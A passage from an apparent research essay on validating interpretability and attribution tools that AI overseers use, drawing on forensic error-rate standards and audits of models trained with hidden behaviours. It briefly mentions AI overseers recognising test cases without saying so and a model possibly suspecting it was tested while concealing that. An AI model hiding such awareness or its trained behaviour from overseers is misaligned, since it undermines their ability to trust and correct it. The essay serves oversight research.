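Wrong-case trials are modelled on Yoo's shuffled evidence packages. Twin models fill a gap in *AuditBench*, where Sheshadri and colleagues gave all 56 models a hidden behaviour. The investigator could miss a hidden behaviour, but there were no ordinary models in which it could report one wrongly.

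Researchers should also keep the test models away from anyone who is still adjusting the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and their published success rates include behaviours from that group. In a validation study, researchers would leave models used for refinement out of the results.

### Hiding the answers and fixing the analysis

Under PCAST's rule, neither the examiner nor anyone who deals with the examiner may know the correct answer, because a colleague could give it away. For an AI match, the overseer should also record a judgment before seeing the model's confidence or another overseer's verdict.

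It is better still if overseers don't know which cases are tests. The US airport security agency tests its checkpoints by sending weapons through in ordinary luggage, and a company could similarly mix planted cases into its overseers' daily work. In 2016 PCAST hoped that large forensic laboratories would widely use such tests within five years, but it did not think it realistic to require them yet. It asked experts to tell juries when a test had not been blind. AI overseers may recognise an artificial case without mentioning it, so asking them whether they noticed one is not a reliable check. Planted cases modelled closely on real users' questions should be harder to recognise.

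The researchers also have to decide in advance how to count inconclusive answers. Every method has drawbacks, so they can publish the raw counts and the error rates under several methods, provided they have already chosen which rate will determine whether the tool passes.

For AI oversight, how a study counts inconclusive verdicts could depend on what happens after them. If the company releases the output anyway, an inconclusive verdict on a harmful output has the same effect as a missed match, and the study should count it as one. If the company sends the output to a human investigator, the inconclusive verdict takes extra time but causes no error, so the study should set a limit on how many it will accept.

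The study also needs a rule for missing answers. An AI overseer may run out of time or refuse to read a harmful document, and dropping those trials would remove some of the most important cases. Cuellar and colleagues point out that drug regulators expect a written plan for missing data before a clinical trial starts.

### Testing the tool, then the overseer

In the first stage, researchers test the tool without an overseer. They measure how often it scores the true source above the close non-matches, and how often it reports a strong match when the true source is missing. A tool that does badly on these measures cannot give an overseer good evidence, so there is no reason to run the second stage.

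A validation study would also need to test the overseer, the person or model reading the explanation, because a tool that performs well may still not help them. Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons why their investigator failed to benefit from informative tools: it used them too little, could not tell useful output from noise, or did not turn the output into a hypothesis. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* makes the philosophical argument that trust in an AI system is justified only if it results from a process that tends to produce the right degree of trust. In oversight, that process includes the overseer.

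In the second stage, researchers randomly assign overseers to judge outputs with no explanation, with the right explanation, or with an explanation from a different case. The invented results below show why the last group matters.

| What overseers saw | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 80% | 40% |
| Output and its own explanation | 90% | 48% |
| Output and an explanation from the wrong case | 89% | 49% |

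Almost any explanation made people more willing to accept whatever output they saw. Without the bottom row, a developer might say that the explanation helped people recognise correct outputs.

Every group needs the same amount of time or computing. *AuditBench* let the investigator write up to 25,000 tokens before guessing, whichever tool it had. Without such a limit, overseers with an explanation might do better only because they spent longer on each case.

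### How many trials

If an overseer judges n non-matching pairs and never declares a match, the false positive rate is probably low, but it may not be zero. With a true rate of p and independent trials, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A study with no errors in 300 trials supports a claim that the error rate is at most 1%, and one with no errors in 3,000 trials supports a claim of at most 0.1%. The approximation is poor for very small studies. For 10 trials it gives 30%, while PCAST gives an exact bound of 26%.

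Even one or two errors raise the number of trials considerably.

| False matches in the study | Trials needed to support 1% | Trials needed to support 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

These are the minimum numbers, and a good tool could easily fail such a small study by bad luck. A tool with a true false positive rate of 0.5% meets a 1% standard, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without an error. With 2,000 trials and up to 12 errors allowed, it would have about an 80% chance of passing.

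All these figures hold only if the trials are independent. If the researchers run 20 trials on each of 15 models, a model that misleads the overseer once is likely to do so again. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per model and ρ is the correlation between trials on the same model. With a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so the 300 trials count as only about 103 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 2.9%.

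Running more trials on the same 15 models would not help much. Even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 150 independent trials (15 divided by 0.1), which gives a bound of 2%. Using more models would be better. Five trials on each of 84 models, or 420 in total, are equivalent to 300 independent trials.

A study with no errors cannot estimate the correlation, so researchers have to take it from earlier work or assume the worst. Cuellar and colleagues assumed the worst in calculating that the false positive rate in the main cartridge-case study could be 18%. They supposed that about 9% of guns always mislead examiners. A study of 37 guns would have a 2.6% chance of including none of these guns, which is just high enough that the study can't rule out the possibility. About 18% of random pairs of guns would contain at least one of them. By similar reasoning, a study in which an overseer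 makes no errors on 15 AI models cannot rule out that the overseer would always be wrong about 18% of models.

Overseers vary too, so the plan has to account for repeated judgments by the same person as well as repeated trials on the same model. Cuellar and colleagues recommend free software from the US Food and Drug Administration for planning medical studies with this structure.

A validation study needs separate trials to measure the false negative rate. If overseers miss 20 of 200 true matches, the estimated rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 15%. Comparing groups of overseers requires a larger sample. If one group accepts 60% of wrong outputs and another accepts 50%, a study needs about 390 independent judgments of wrong outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

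### Who should run the study

The company that sells a tool should not decide whether it passes. PCAST points to drug trials, which independent researchers carry out even when the manufacturer pays for them. Cuellar and colleagues suggest that outside researchers and practitioners also review the design and statistical plan before the study begins, when they can still correct mistakes.

Keeping the developer out of an AI study is harder, because planting a cause requires access to the model's training. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), investigators of AI incidents who have the model's weights and training data can trace a behaviour to particular examples. Those who see only inputs and outputs often have to study a substitute model, and their conclusions deserve less confidence.

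Outsiders could prepare the training batches and label them with codes, so that the developer would train the models without knowing which batches were meant to cause a behaviour and which were harmless controls. The outsiders would keep the key until all the verdicts were in. The developer could still guess by reading the documents, so this would only reduce the problem.

### When to test again

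A validation result applies to the model, data and kinds of question in the study, so a change to any of these calls for a new test. A new overseer also calls for one, as does a much larger search collection, because it produces more coincidental matches. If the overseer is an AI model, even a new prompt may change its verdicts.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that providers sometimes update models without telling users, and that there is no established way to prove which version produced an output. An overseer who can't confirm the version can't be sure the validation still applies. A company could at least run the same test cases through the model every day and investigate any change in the matches.

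A small retest after each update can catch a large rise in the false positive rate but may miss a smaller one. If the rate has risen to 5%, 100 trials have a 99% chance of producing at least one false match. If it has risen from 0.1% to 1%, the chance is only 63%. Even 100 trials without an error would support an upper bound of just 3%, so a full study would be needed before claiming a rate of 0.1% again.

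### What a tested match may be used for

The amount of evidence a match needs depends on how people will use it. PCAST states only that a forensic method's false positive rate should certainly be below 5%, and perhaps much lower. The stricter limits below are proposals for AI matches.

| Use | Example | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Lead for further inquiry | An investigator reads the flagged documents, then tests whether they caused the answer | For the same effort, the tool finds more true causes than a simpler search does; someone checks every lead by other means |
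| One item among several | A safety review considers the match alongside tests of the model's behaviour | Both error rates for the current model and kind of case; a false positive bound of 1%; overseers who do better with the right explanation than with none or a wrong one; evidence that the other items don't share its errors |
| Sole ground for a decision | A company withdraws a model because of the match | All of the above, with a false positive bound of 0.1%; similar results from separate groups, on natural as well as planted causes; blind tests in ordinary work; a high enough base rate |

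If only 1 case in 1,000 is real, even a tool that finds 90% of real cases and has a false positive rate of 0.1% would be right in only about 47% of its matches. A match should therefore not be the sole basis for any decision.

### Which requirements existing studies meet

The best-known AI studies each meet some of the requirements.

| Study | Main result | Known causes | Close non-matches | Wrong-case explanations | Overseer with and without the explanation | Both error rates |
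|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanawa and colleagues | Gradient cosine did best on tests of plausibility | No | No | No | No overseer | No |
| Kim and colleagues (*HIVE*) | People believed about 60% of explanations for wrong predictions | No, only correct labels | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues | Look-alike documents defeated most standard methods | Yes | Yes | No | No overseer | Recall only |
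| Yoo | An AI auditor cited evidence from the wrong case just as readily | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | The best tool raised success from 35.5% to 58.0% | Yes | No | No | Yes | Detection only |
| Zhong and colleagues | Similarity-based tools did not improve predictions | Yes | No | No | Yes | One accuracy figure |
| Karvonen and colleagues | No tool improved predictions | Yes, from experiments | Yes | No | Yes | One combined score |

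The study by Karvonen and colleagues comes closest to meeting the five requirements in the table. It would meet all five if it added explanations from the wrong case and reported the two error rates separately. Outsiders would still need to confirm its results, because all four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, one of the tools they tested. Their involvement makes their finding that the tool did not help more convincing, but would have made a favourable result less so.

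### Validating the output instead of the explanation

Some forensic scientists would question the need to validate explanations at all. In *The opacity myth*, Morrison, Basu and colleagues (2022) argue that a court can trust a system's output if tests show that the system works well enough under conditions like those of the case, even if jurors don't understand the method. The researchers develop such systems and say that they understand how the methods work, whereas human judgment is opaque and hard to test. They were replying to the interviews by Swofford and Champod, in which one judge wanted to know the error rate "at a minimum" but was suspicious of a method that nobody could explain.

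In *From understanding to justifying*, Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024) also reject the demand for understanding, but they want more than a good test score. Under their theory, computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing an AI system's output if they have good grounds to think the system reliable. Those grounds can be technical, such as validation for the conditions of the case; scientific, such as the knowledge that voices differ between people; or social, such as acceptance by experts and use by qualified staff.

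To show that accuracy alone is not enough, Durán and colleagues cite a 2016 study that claimed to tell criminals from other people by their faces with about 95% accuracy. They reject the result, even though software could have highlighted the facial features behind each verdict, because no scientific theory connects those features with crime.

In *Interpretable algorithmic forensics* (2023), the law professor Brandon Garrett and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argue that models designed to be interpretable can be more accurate than black boxes, so courts need not sacrifice accuracy for clarity. In *The Right to a Glass Box*, they call for a presumption in favour of interpretable AI in criminal cases unless the government has strong evidence against it. Babic and Cohen (2023) agree with Garrett and Rudin that explanations added after the fact are often of little value, and call them "insincere-by-design",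 but think interpretable models can involve a real loss of performance.

The compression experiment with ProtoPNet supports Morrison and colleagues. The networks were designed to be interpretable, but their flaw was exposed only by a test on uncompressed photographs, so an interpretable model needs validation as much as any other.

A validation study can miss errors that occur only in conditions no one thought to test. Durán and colleagues mention a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If all the test photographs of wolves had also shown snow, the classifier would have passed. A displayed match between two snowy backgrounds could have prompted someone to test a husky in the snow. The explanation would then have been useful for suggesting the test, but the evidence about the classifier would have come from the test result.

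Testing a model's outputs also can't replace the match when the match is the result someone needs. A company that wants to know which documents taught its model to give bad advice can't learn this from the model's accuracy. It has to test whether the documents the matching tool identifies actually caused the bad advice, much as Morrison and colleagues would validate a voice comparison.

Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic has used interpretability tools on questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether a Claude model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They recommend testing the tools on similar questions with known answers. Failing these tests would be a reason to doubt a tool's answer to the real question, though passing them would not prove that the tool works on it.

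### Planted causes and natural ones

A tool that easily finds planted causes may still miss natural ones. To investigate this, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to give small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They adjusted each method so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried to detect the quirks with four tools for reading or altering the models' internal activity.

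The tools' success depended heavily on the training method, and also on the quirk, the type of model and how the researchers generated the training data. The most realistic of the seven methods mixed the quirk into a stage of the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards, which often made the quirk harder to detect. Training a fresh model on the answers of one that already had the quirk usually made detection much harder still. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the size of these effects may differ in larger models.

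*AuditBench* shows a similar pattern in a much larger model. The most successful tool found the hidden behaviour in about 85% of runs on models that had learned it from documents describing it. The tool's overall rate was 58%, so its rate on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations works out to about 31%.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours can be too easy to detect because narrow training often leaves a trace unrelated to the current conversation. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, for instance, an investigator can look for a concept that is active even though nobody has mentioned it. Natural behaviours usually depend on something in the prompt, so the active concepts don't stand out in this way.

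A tool that fails on planted causes is unlikely to be reliable on natural ones, but success on planted causes is weaker evidence that it is reliable. Researchers should plant each behaviour in several ways and report the results separately, since an average would depend on how many of the methods were easy for the tool. They should also add natural behaviours whose causes they have confirmed by editing prompts or retraining. Without these natural cases, the study can support using a match as a lead, but not as the sole ground for a decision.

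### Models that change every few months

A full study could take longer than a model stays in use, but some of the work is cheap. Each investigation by Karvonen and colleagues cost $1 to $2 and produced up to two false claims for testing, so 3,000 false claims would cost at least $1,500 to $3,000. Claims from the same investigation are related, so they would count as fewer than 3,000 independent trials. These claims cover only causes in the prompt. Retraining models to confirm causes in the training data costs far more, and studies with human overseers take time to organise.

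Developers can prepare the questions, planted documents and analysis plan once and reuse them for each new version, as long as they keep the test material out of the training data. They would still have to retrain the planted models and their twins. AI overseers could then repeat their part of the study within days.

Until the validation study is finished, overseers could use a new model's matches only as leads. If the developer replaces the model before then, its matches would never be used as more than leads. This would be inconvenient for a company that wants to automate decisions, but its investigators could still follow up the matches and test the suspected causes directly.
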